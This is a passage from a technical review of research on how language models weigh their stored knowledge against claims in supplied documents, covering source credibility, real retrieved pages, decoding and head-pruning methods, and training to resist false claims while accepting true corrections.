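All three studies found that the stated source of a claim changes how models answer, and that models generally favor claims from documents and institutions over claims from individuals. Shapira and colleagues found large differences between speakers, but Li and colleagues found a small one that better wording almost erased. In Schuster and colleagues' tests, a second copy of a table outweighed the effect of the source.

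The strength of the labels explains some of this, since "documents say" gives a model much less reason to trust a claim than a peer-reviewed reference does. Differences between models may also contribute. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B, which Li and colleagues also tested, responded almost equally to true claims from a user (5.91) and from a reliable source (6.14). Sonnet 5 distinguished between the two sources more clearly, though for Opus 5 the difference was only 6 points.

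A professor was far more persuasive than the user in Shapira and colleagues' study, while academic titles barely mattered in another. These results may be compatible, because the professor teaches the subject of the question and is therefore more likely to know the answer. A title in front of an invented name doesn't make someone more likely to know a stranger's date of birth, so the models may have been right to give it little weight.

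The findings conflict more seriously on the number of sources. Two experts who agreed were among the credible sources that moved models much more than the user did, but naming two social media accounts above one table had little effect. Shapira and colleagues described the experts as independent and qualified, so that description, rather than the number of experts, may explain their result. Nobody has yet varied the number of sources while keeping their quality and the amount of text the same.

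Li and colleagues' results also suggest that the trade-off between resisting false claims and accepting true ones is not fixed. They trained two small models on questions with every combination of true and false claims from users and documents. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model kept a right answer against a false claim, and the percentage in which it accepted a true correction.

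| Model | Kept right answer before | Kept right answer after | Accepted correction before | Accepted correction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 25 | 59 | 86 | 65 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 67 | 92 | 65 |

Both models became less willing to accept corrections, as Shapira and colleagues would predict, but their resistance rose by much more than this willingness fell. Some of the gain came from better knowledge of the subject. Training on the same kinds of questions without any claims raised resistance by 13 points in each model and made them more accurate when no claim was present. The rest came from practice with claims, but that practice covered only the kinds of questions and claim templates used in training, so the gain may not carry over to labels or arguments the models weren't trained on.

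## Real documents and deployed systems

Researchers wrote or altered most of the texts in the experiments described so far. Documents from the web and reference works differ in that most are meant to be true, they often mention more than one possible answer, and many don't settle the question.

### Documents that correct a wrong answer

In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov and colleagues followed the standard procedure with models from 2023 and questions from six reading datasets, but kept only the cases where the model's answer was wrong and the document contradicted it with the right one. For example, one model answered that Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873, but the disease was cholera, according to a passage about his life.

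The table gives the results for Llama2-7B, in percent. The last column comes from a later test, in which the researchers added the model's wrong answer to the prompt.

| Dataset | Changed to the right answer | Kept its wrong answer | Gave another wrong answer | Kept its wrong answer when the prompt repeated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 79.6 | 1.4 | 19.0 | 12.5 |
| SQuAD | 90.3 | 0.4 | 9.3 | 12.0 |
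| NewsQA | 72.0 | 0.8 | 27.1 | 7.6 |
| TriviaQA | 79.3 | 3.4 | 17.3 | 11.0 |
| SearchQA | 61.5 | 2.2 | 36.3 | 6.6 |
| HotpotQA | 79.6 | 1.3 | 19.0 | 7.3 |

Mixtral-8x7B also changed its wrong answer to the correct one about 77% of the time on average, and it kept its wrong answer at most 6.2% of the time. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models' tendency to ignore retrieved documents is not a significant problem in practice.

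The researchers read about 100 of Mixtral's "other wrong answers" on Natural Questions, and only about a third were real failures, such as misreading a table or picking the wrong name from the passage. In 42 the format was wrong, in 10 the model gave a second correct answer, and in 13 the model was right and the dataset was wrong.

Scoring also affects how firmly models appear to hold wrong answers. When the researchers counted only exact matches as correct and skipped their filtering, Llama2-7B's memorization ratio on Natural Questions rose from about 2% to about 16%. This supports the suspicion that strict scoring inflated the 50.7% that Jin and colleagues found for ChatGPT's wrong answers, though strict scoring probably doesn't explain the whole figure.

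The high rate of correction can't show whether the models would have resisted false documents. Every document was true and contained the answer, so a model that copied whatever it read would have done very well. The prompt for most datasets also told the model to extract the answer directly from the text.

### When the document also contains the wrong answer

In some of the remaining failures, the document mentioned the model's wrong answer as well as the right one. For example, the model had answered that Beyoncé was the main performer at the Super Bowl 50 halftime show, and the passage names Coldplay as the headliner, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. Depending on the dataset, Llama2-7B was 4.0 to 10.7 percentage points more likely to keep its wrong answer when the document mentioned it, and Mixtral was 2.1 to 10.0 points more likely.

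Kortukov and colleagues call this *parametric bias*. But a passage that names three performers is also harder to read than a passage that names one, whatever the model believed beforehand. The researchers therefore edited the prompts, first by blanking out the start of the wrong answer wherever it appeared. Models then kept that answer slightly less often, by at most 1.8 points, but they didn't give the right answer more often. They mostly made a different mistake instead, so some of these passages were hard for them.

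The researchers then did the reverse and added the model's wrong answer after the document, labeled "Unrelated text". The addition makes no claim and is labeled as irrelevant, yet Llama2-7B kept its wrong answer on 12.5% of Natural Questions instead of 1.4%. A control that added a name the model had never given would make this result easier to interpret, because small models sometimes copy any name near the question, as Fouilhé and colleagues found with negated sentences.

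The problem is probably common in practice, because a document that corrects an old answer often has to mention it. For example, a report of the 2026 World Cup final names Argentina, the answer an older model would give when asked who won the latest World Cup.

### Evidence retrieved for real claims

A page returned by a search engine may not contain the answer. In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) collected 1,329 claims that professional fact-checkers had reviewed. For each claim they gathered up to five passages: the fact-checker's own summary, and the paragraphs from Google and Bing results that best matched the claim. Crowdworkers judged that half of the passages neither supported nor refuted the claim.

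The researchers compared this collection, called DRUID, with two constructed ones: CounterFact, made of single sentences with a swapped fact, and ConflictQA, made of the passages that Xie and colleagues built. The real passages were longer than CounterFact's, used hedged language more often, and were less likely to name the people and places in the claim. Supporting passages in DRUID contradicted Llama 3.1 8B 58% of the time, compared with 97% for supporting passages in CounterFact and 71% for refuting passages in ConflictQA. Hagström and colleagues describe such conflicts as rare in retrieved text, which is too strong for a rate of 58%, though that rate covers only passages that take a side.

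To measure how far a passage moved a model, they had it judge each claim as true, false or undecided, with and without the passage, and compared the probabilities:

change for one verdict = (after − before) / (1 − before) if the probability rose, or (after − before) / before if it fell

score = average of the three changes, with the sign reversed for the verdicts that the passage should make less likely

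Suppose a passage refutes a claim, and the probability of "false" rises from 30% to 65%, while "true" falls from 60% to 30% and "undecided" from 10% to 5%. Each probability has moved half as far as it could, so the score is 0.5. A negative score means the model's probabilities moved away from the passage's verdict.

On both constructed sets, Llama 3.1 8B and the older Pythia 6.9B responded much more to supporting passages than to refuting ones, and refuting passages often had negative scores, especially in ConflictQA. This is surprising because the models in Xie and colleagues' tests almost always followed the contrary passages. However, those models chose between two answers, while Llama and Pythia judged a claim. On the real passages, negative scores were rare, and the gap between supporting and refuting passages was smaller.

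Hagström and colleagues then checked which features of a passage predicted a higher score and found that hardly any did. Word overlap with the claim predicted the use of supporting passages in ConflictQA but not in DRUID, and references to outside sources had little connection with the score in either dataset. Llama made less use of long refuting passages. The clearest predictor was whether a refuting passage came from a fact-checking site, since both models responded more to those that did. The researchers suggest that such pages use assertive language and address the claim directly, with several arguments. Many also state a verdict, however, so they combine a bare assertion with a reasoned case.

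*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, widened the comparison. It tested 11 models, up to GPT-4.1, on CounterFact, DRUID, and Natural Questions passages with a swapped name. The researchers measured prior strength as the probability of the model's top answer without any text. On CounterFact, models followed a contradicting sentence less often when prior strength was high, with a rank correlation of −0.44. On the swapped passages, the correlation was 0.09. One possible explanation is that a longer passage can override a confident answer when a single sentence can't. The questions also differ, because the researchers chose CounterFact facts that Pythia had memorized, whereas a confident answer to a Natural Questions item may be wrong.

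The DRUID figure, 0.26, isn't comparable with either because its "conflicting" category includes passages that leave the claim open. The right response to those passages is to withhold a verdict.

*CUB* mainly compared techniques that change how much a model relies on its context. Three of them made models follow CounterFact's one-sentence contradictions almost perfectly, but none came close to that gain on the other two datasets. Results on one-sentence contradictions are therefore a poor guide to results on fuller text, even when that text is still partly artificial.

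### Real sources that disagree

An assistant that searches the web usually reads several pages at once. The 25% figure that Liu and Roth cite for conflicting search results comes from Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*. They took about 1,500 questions that earlier annotators had labeled unambiguous, collected up to ten Google results for each, and asked a trained annotator whether different results led to different answers. For the date of Kendrick Lamar's first album, the results pointed to 2003, 2011 and the end of the 2010s. This definition is looser than contradiction, since two results can suggest different answers without ruling each other out. Only one annotator judged each question, and when an author checked 50 of them, the judgments agreed moderately well (Cohen's kappa of 0.615).

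Models did worse when the results disagreed. Claude 3 Sonnet matched the reference answer exactly on 35.8% of questions with conflicting results and 53.1% of the others, and a GPT-4o model did so on 42.5% and 54.1%. The conflict may not be the whole cause, because nearly 40% of questions beginning with "how" had conflicting results, against about 20% of those beginning with "who", and answers to "how" questions are harder to match word for word.

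Annotators most often chose the answer that the most results supported, and next looked to the source or their own common sense. But only 29% of the conflicts had an answer supported by at least half of the results, and telling models to take a majority vote changed their scores by less than 3 points. Giving GPT-4o only results from trusted sites lowered its average word overlap with the right answer from 67.3% to 62.0%, presumably because some of the discarded pages contained the right answer. Liu and colleagues didn't record what the models believed without the results, so their test covers conflicts between documents, not conflicts between documents and a model's memory.

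*WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) studies disagreement between equally reputable texts, using passages that Wikipedia's editors had marked as inconsistent. The researchers checked 261 of these marks, confirmed 130, and wrote 253 questions whose answer depends on the passage. According to one passage, two monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse; according to another, three do. About a third of the questions require the reader to work out the conflict, for instance by subtracting the number of dead from the number of passengers on the *Lusitania*. Because the researchers started from marked articles, the collection doesn't show how common contradictions are in Wikipedia as a whole.

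They graded the replies to 48 of the questions by hand. With two passages, a reply counted as correct only if it reported both answers, said they conflicted, and didn't favor either. The table gives the percentage of correct replies.

| Model | First passage only | Second passage only | Both passages | Both passages, told to consider conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 92.7 | 82.9 | 2.1 | 20.8 |
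| Mixtral-8x7B | 97.6 | 92.7 | 4.2 | 14.6 |
| Llama-2-70B | 87.8 | 90.2 | 4.2 | 22.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 95.1 | 92.7 | 10.4 | 43.8 |
| GPT-4 | 97.6 | 87.8 | 6.3 | 10.4 |

The models could read each passage, but they usually answered from one and left out the other. When Hou and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly whether the passages contradicted each other, it found and explained the conflict about 88% of the time. But when the researchers edited the passages to agree, GPT-4 confirmed this for only 44% of the pairs and invented a conflict for the others, so asking it to check for conflicts would give users many false alarms.

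Newer models still tend to present one side. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B web pages that disagreed on a question, such as those Wan, Wallace and Klein had collected, and asked for a three-paragraph report. They split each report into separate claims and counted the share that some pages supported and others contradicted. A claim that acknowledged both sides counted as supported by the pages on both sides. With a plain prompt the share was 51% to 54%, and detailed instructions to hedge and attribute hardly changed it. The measure may be too harsh on careful reports, because the scoring can split a statement like "one source reports X, another reports Y" into two one-sided claims.

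### Deployed assistants

A search assistant may repeat a false claim from a page for at least three reasons. The page may have overridden something the model knew, the model may have known nothing about the subject, or the model may have been summarizing the page as instructed without adopting the claim. Only the first is a badly resolved knowledge conflict. The second is credulity, since the model had no belief to give up.

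Google's advice to eat a rock a day looks like the first kind, because a capable model very probably knows that rocks aren't food. To confirm this, someone would have to ask the same model the same question without the satirical article. The third explanation would also fit if the system had been told to stay close to the search results, but an outsider can't tell that from the published answer.

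Liu and colleagues describe a different kind of failure, one that involved no planted pages. In September 2025 they asked Perplexity, a commercial search assistant, whether everyone should get vaccinated. It retrieved several reliable documents with differing views and answered that vaccination is strongly recommended for everyone. It didn't mention exceptions such as severe allergies, although some of the documents listed them and the underlying model very likely knew about them. This is a single example, and a user who asked again might have received a fuller answer.

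Honest pages can also mislead in large numbers. In another experiment, the same researchers gave a model ten Google results and asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore. It first answered correctly that only importing and selling gum are illegal. After a second pass alerted it to conflicts among the results, it switched to the wrong answer, citing four documents that called chewing itself illegal. The first answer already drew on the search results, so the switch doesn't show that the documents overrode the model's training. It does show that a model can abandon a correct answer when several pages share a mistake, a problem that a majority vote would make worse.

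### Why real documents can't isolate a cause

The pages that influenced models most in DRUID came from fact-checking sites. They address the exact claim, give several arguments, often state a verdict, and are usually right. Any of these features could explain their influence, and a correlation with one of them also reflects the others. Hagström and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't establish causes and that real text probably contains many confounders. A weak correlation doesn't rule out an effect either, because opposing effects could cancel out. A longer passage, for example, may offer more reasons but also more distracting names.

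In real documents, the effect of truth is especially hard to separate from the effects of other features. A model that changes its answer about Tesla's illness from malaria to cholera after reading a document may already have given cholera nearly as high a probability, because the true fact was probably in its training data. A random false answer would not have started with that advantage. A fair comparison would need real documents that give false answers to questions the model gets right, matched to the true documents for length and relevance. Editing one feature of a real page at a time, as Wan, Wallace and Klein did, better isolates what causes a model to change its answer, but makes the page partly artificial.

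Experiments with invented passages can't supply the frequencies needed for the likelihood ratios in Bayes' rule. Real documents are better suited to measuring them. The annotators of the Google results marked the answer they thought correct and the results that supported each rival answer. For short factual questions, those records could give a first estimate of how much a single search result should count.

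## Attempts to make models accept good evidence and reject bad

A model that weighed each text correctly would accept true corrections and reject false claims. Many attempts to improve models only change how much they trust any text, so the models accept more of both or less of both. Shapira and colleagues found that prompting models not to defer and removing some of their weights made them resist false claims better, but also made them less responsive to credible sources.

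### Making the text count for more

*Trusting Your Evidence* introduced context-aware decoding, which changes how a model chooses each token and needs no training. The model computes its scores for the next token twice, once with the text in the prompt and once without it. The method then combines them:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the text − α × score without the text

The score (or logit) is the number the model converts into a probability, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. At α = 0 the model behaves as usual. The researchers set α to 0.5 for summaries and 1 for knowledge conflicts.

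The adjustment favors answers that became more likely because of the text. Suppose a model gives answer B a probability of 5% without the text and 40% with it, and gives A the rest. Even with the text, it would normally answer A. With α = 1, and answers that are one token long, the adjustment raises the probability of B to about 89%. In terms of Bayes' rule, the text multiplied the odds of B by about 13, and the method squares that factor to about 160. An irrelevant text multiplies the odds by 1, so squaring has no effect. But the method doesn't distinguish true texts from false ones.

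The researchers tested it on Natural Questions with the original documents, and again with the answers in those documents swapped by Longpre and colleagues' method. The table shows how often, in percent, models gave the document's answer.

| Model | Original document, normal decoding | Original document, adjusted | Swapped document, normal decoding | Swapped document, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
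| LLaMA-30B | 23.8 | 34.0 | 9.6 | 37.7 |
| OPT-30B | 29.4 | 35.5 | 14.7 | 29.0 |
| GPT-Neo-20B | 22.8 | 32.1 | 16.1 | 36.8 |
| FLAN-T5-11B | 85.5 | 82.5 | 73.0 | 77.1 |

The researchers count every increase as an improvement, but the increases in the last column make the answers worse for a user who wants the truth. LLaMA-30B gave right answers 10 points more often with true documents and false answers 28 points more often with swapped documents.

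Whether the adjustment is justified depends on how much weight the model already gives to text. Setting α to 1 doubles the shift in log-odds that a text causes. This would help models like those Imran and colleagues tested, which shifted less than half as far as they should have, but harm models like Gemma 3, which in Kumaran and colleagues' test already shifted too far when an adviser disagreed.

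Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to ignore their memory and answer only from the text, which is how they define a trustworthy model. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates replies and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. When a passage contained a false answer in place of the true one, replies were rewarded for giving the false answer and penalized for including the true one.

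Before training, Llama-2-7B-chat gave the swapped answer on 46.0% of the questions it could answer correctly from memory. After training, it did so on 94.9%, and its memorization ratio fell from 40.0% to 0.7%. Results were mixed on the generated passages from Xie and colleagues' PopQA data. The base version of Llama-2-7B followed them more often than before (81.2%, up from 71.4%), but Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B followed them less often. The published results for the last two models are identical, at 66.14% with a memorization ratio of 12.24%, so one model's figures may be a copying error.

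The reward also penalizes replies that give both answers, even though these would alert the user to the conflict. Without this training, GPT-4 often gave both answers, which explains how it could include the passage's answer 77.4% of the time and still have a memorization ratio of 76.2%.

Both methods help when the text is true and the model's memory is out of date. When the text is false, they weaken the model's main defense, its own knowledge. An instruction to answer from that knowledge, like the one Jeripity Venkata used, has the opposite effect and would make a model miss true corrections.

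### Switching off attention heads

Other researchers have looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers from memory or from the text. Most of this work concerns attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. GPT-2 XL, an older open model, has 1,200 of them.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, gave models a false sentence such as "The capital of France is Rome" and then asked for the capital. They found that information about the question reaches the last token first. In later layers, attention heads they call *memory heads* recall the true capital from training, while others they call *context heads* copy the false one from the sentence.

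To find the important heads, the researchers ran each prompt a second time with the false capital replaced by a blank. They then reran the original prompt with one head's activity taken from the blanked version, and measured how far the balance shifted between the answer from memory and the answer from the text. Across eight open models, setting the heads that favored the text to zero raised the average rate of answering from memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, and setting the heads that favored memory to zero raised the average rate of answering from the text from 50.3% to 88.8%.

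This lets an operator adjust the model in either direction, but the operator has to choose which. The pruned model is no better at telling a true sentence from a false one.

An experiment by Jin and colleagues may explain an odd result from Xie and colleagues, whose models resisted contrary passages much better once the prompt included the models' own background text. When the prompt gave GPT-2 XL one sentence naming the true capital and one naming a false one, the model chose the true one 97.6% of the time. But it copied that answer from the sentence and no longer recalled it from training. Written support for an answer may therefore affect the reply through a different mechanism than the same knowledge held in memory.

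Jin and colleagues compared bare claims with supported ones only in passing, when they had GPT-3.5 rewrite the false sentences as documents to check whether pruning still worked. Pruning did still work, although they had chosen the heads using bare sentences. Without pruning, GPT-2 XL answered from memory less often with documents than with bare sentences (47.2%, down from 59.2%), while LLaMA2-7B did so far more often (95.5%, up from 46.3%). They do not explain the LLaMA2-7B result, which is the opposite of what Xie and colleagues found with generated passages.

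In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) compared bare assertion with evidence more directly. For the same kinds of fact, they used both a one-sentence false claim and a coherent passage with persuasive evidence for the false answer. They then removed parts of Gemma-2B, a small open model, and recorded how each answer's probability changed.

After a bare sentence, removing a component sometimes made the true answer more likely and sometimes less likely, but after a coherent passage, removing almost any component made it more likely. The table shows the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer after a bare sentence, with changes in percentage points.

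| Head removed | False answer, bare sentence | True answer, bare sentence | False answer, passage | True answer, passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +18 | −3 | +4 | −3 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +16 | −4 | +8 | −4 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +13 | −8 | −17 | +9 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +11 | −3 | −13 | +7 |

The last two heads favored the true answer when the model was given a bare sentence and the false answer when it was given a passage. Fouilhé and colleagues cite this as a sign that heads can change roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, and that intervening on a single head may not steer a model reliably. However, replacing a sentence with a persuasive passage is not a slight change. The result suggests that models process supported and unsupported claims differently inside, which a following rate alone can't show. The passages were also longer, so the result doesn't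 show that the reasons in them cause the difference.

Removing more of the helpful heads sometimes worked worse than removing fewer. After reading a passage, the model gave the true answer a probability of 3%. Removing the best head raised this to 12%, the best three to 24%, and the best ten to only 14%. Li and colleagues therefore choose heads that help, or at least do no harm, under every kind of conflict. They run the model once to record those heads' outputs, then run it again and add scaled copies of those outputs. Their method nearly reversed the models' preference for the text, even when the passages were coherent. Like pruning, it can favor memory or text, and someone must decide beforehand which to trust.

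### Training a model to resist and to accept

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models on both abilities at once. They had two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, debate trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, a persuader argued from logic, emotion or credibility, and a listener received instructions to be either receptive or resistant. The models wrote several alternative replies at each turn, so each debate branched into a tree. The researchers scored every reply:

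score of a reply = 1 if its answer is right, otherwise 0, + the scores of all the replies to it

A reply could score well by leading to right answers later. The researchers paired alternative replies that gave different answers and trained models to prefer the one with the higher score. Some pairs rewarded keeping a right answer, and others rewarded giving up a wrong one. They trained three versions of each model, one on an equal mix of the two kinds of pair and the others on only one kind each.

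Half of the test questions came with a true correction of a wrong answer, and the other half with a false challenge to a correct answer. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model responded correctly.

| Training | Mistral-7B, kept right answer | Mistral-7B, accepted correction | Llama-8B, kept right answer | Llama-8B, accepted correction | Llama-70B, kept right answer | Llama-70B, accepted correction |
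|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 65.6 | 27.1 | 59.2 | 54.5 | 61.5 |
| Accepting only | 20.9 | 62.6 | 27.6 | 57.4 | 41.7 | 66.2 |
| Resisting only | 64.7 | 22.4 | 54.7 | 19.4 | 50.7 | 13.7 |
| Both | 53.0 | 59.2 | 61.7 | 60.2 | 80.4 | 68.7 |

Training only on resisting made the two smaller models much better at keeping right answers and much worse at accepting corrections. In one example, the model had said that only Geoff Hurst scored for England in the 1966 World Cup final. When told that Martin Peters also scored, the model trained to resist invented an own goal by a German player to explain Peters's goal away. Llama-70B gained no resistance, partly because it had learned to refuse to answer in some training runs, so its figures overstate the harm from learning to resist.

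Training the Llama models both to accept corrections and to keep right answers improved both abilities, which is the best evidence here that the two can be separated. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues write that this training consistently improved both, but Mistral-7B accepted corrections 6 percentage points less often afterward. Its overall score still rose from 45.4% to 56.1%, because it kept right answers 28 points more often. Llama-8B rose from 43.2% to 61.0%, and Llama-70B from 58.0% to 74.6%. A model that always or never switched its answer would average 50%, and both Mistral-7B and Llama-8B were below that before training.

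On a separate set of persuasive false claims, Llama-70B adopted the claim 60.8% of the time without training, 22.7% after training on both accepting and resisting, and 15.1% after training only on resisting. A test of resistance alone would have favored the version trained only on resisting, even though it rejected most true corrections.

### How the trained model decides

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then tried to predict when the trained Llama-8B would change its answer. They used the probabilities the model gave to its own answer and the proposed one, how confident each speaker sounded, how much the model's answers varied over repeated tries, and whether the proposed answer was right. The two probabilities alone predicted 95.9% of its decisions, and the other information added almost nothing. The model switched when it rated the proposed answer more plausible than its own.

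This rule is sensible for trivia, because a model often has some knowledge of the right answer even when it gives a wrong one. But the rule relies mainly on what the model already knows. The prediction was made without measuring argument quality, and including it could have improved the prediction only slightly. A model that follows this rule might reject a true report that Spain won the 2026 World Cup, however well documented, if it considered Argentina the more likely winner. There is no sign that the training, which improved the model's judgment of answers, also improved its judgment of evidence.

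The benefit extended beyond trivia. The researchers paired Llama-70B with Llama-8B to discuss reasoning questions from StrategyQA. Without training, the pair averaged 78.5% when the small model answered first and 73.2% when the large one did. After the large model received balanced training, the averages were 77.7% and 78.5%, respectively. The training largely removed the effect of order but didn't raise the best result.

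### Choosing between memory and text

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) introduces Knowledgeable-R1, a method that uses reinforcement learning to reward right answers, whether they come from the model's memory or the text. Ordinary reinforcement learning with documents has trouble teaching a model to reject a false one. With the document in the prompt, the model rarely gives the answer it remembers, so training seldom has a chance to reward that answer.

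Knowledgeable-R1 gets around this by first having the model answer without the document. Training then treats that answer as a possible reply to the prompt with the document, and compares it with the answers the model gives after reading the text:

advantage of a reply = (its reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If the remembered answer is right and the others are wrong, it has a positive advantage, and training makes the model more likely to give it even when given the document. When a remembered answer does worse than the others, another rule reduces its penalty by multiplying it by a factor between 0.01 and 1, which training adjusts. In the tests with false documents, the factor reached 0.01 within eight steps, so remembered answers could get full credit when they did better and almost no penalty when they did worse.

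The training data contained equal numbers of true and false documents. The table compares the method with ordinary reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B, giving the percentage of right answers in each of the four cases of a knowledge conflict. The first two columns of results are for questions whose documents contain several conflicts, and the last two are for simple questions. (The researchers label the first set as multi-step reasoning, but its figures match their results for multiple conflicts.)

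| Who has the right answer | Several conflicts, ordinary training | Several conflicts, Knowledgeable-R1 | Simple questions, ordinary training | Simple questions, Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and document | 93.2 | 95.2 | 97.3 | 97.8 |
| Model only | 46.5 | 79.6 | 62.5 | 66.0 |
| Document only | 72.2 | 69.1 | 72.0 | 73.1 |
| Neither | 10.4 | 22.6 | 8.6 | 11.9 |

When there were several conflicts, the model resisted false documents 33 points more often and accepted true corrections only 3 points less often, which is strong evidence against a fixed trade-off between the two. But on simple questions, the method added little to ordinary training.

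In the last row, where neither the model nor the document had the right answer, Knowledgeable-R1 still answered correctly more than twice as often as ordinary training did on the questions with several conflicts. Neither a better choice of source nor resistance to false text can explain that gain. Training may have improved the model's recall, as it did when Li, Chu and colleagues trained models on questions without any claims.

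The abstract's claim of no loss when the documents are accurate holds against the untrained model but not against ordinary reinforcement learning, which scored up to 2.5 points higher with Qwen2.5-7B and up to 4.3 points higher with Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers could close this gap by giving more weight to document-based answers, but that reduced resistance somewhat. When prompts contained passages on both sides, the benefit was small for Qwen (76.3%, against 75.3% for ordinary training) and absent for Llama (73.7% against 76.6%). The paper's discussion of the results swaps the two Llama figures.

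The true and false documents in training came from the same collection as those in the test, so the model may have learned to recognize that collection's false passages. Even when only 1% of the training documents were false, it resisted false passages better than a model given ordinary training, which suggests it had learned more than how often documents are false. It also did well on two question sets it hadn't trained on, but those mixed useful passages with irrelevant ones. The researchers didn't test it on false documents from another source, or compare well-supported false claims with bare ones.

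### Fine-tuning against persuasion

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, trained six models only to resist persuasion. They fine-tuned each model on 400 questions that models had answered correctly and then got wrong after up to four persuasive messages. The training replies pointed out the persuasive tactics and kept the right answer. Their main measure, robustness, is 100% minus the share of questions on which a model switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The table compares fine-tuning with no intervention and with an instruction to maintain correct answers.

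| Model | No intervention | Instruction | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.7 | 72.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33.1 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.1 | 39.2 | 13.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.1 | 24.5 | 11.5 |

GPT-4o-mini became almost impossible to mislead, but the Llama models barely changed, even after training on cases where models had failed. The gap may come from the training method rather than the models, because Huang and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service and the others with QLoRA, which needs less memory and adjusts only a small set of added weights. Most of GPT-4o-mini's gain came from the instruction alone.

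Huang and colleagues' test used only false claims, as did Wan, Wu and colleagues' test of warnings before fabricated evidence. Huang and colleagues also measured the fine-tuned models' accuracy before any persuasion, and GPT-4o-mini answered 94.2% of questions correctly. Neither this accuracy nor resistance to false claims shows whether a model would accept a true correction, so GPT-4o-mini's robustness could reflect good judgment or a general reluctance to change its answers. Training a model only to resist persuasion can greatly reduce how often it accepts corrections. In Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' test, such training raised the share of right answers Mistral-7B kept by 39 points but lowered the share of corrections it accepted by 43 points.
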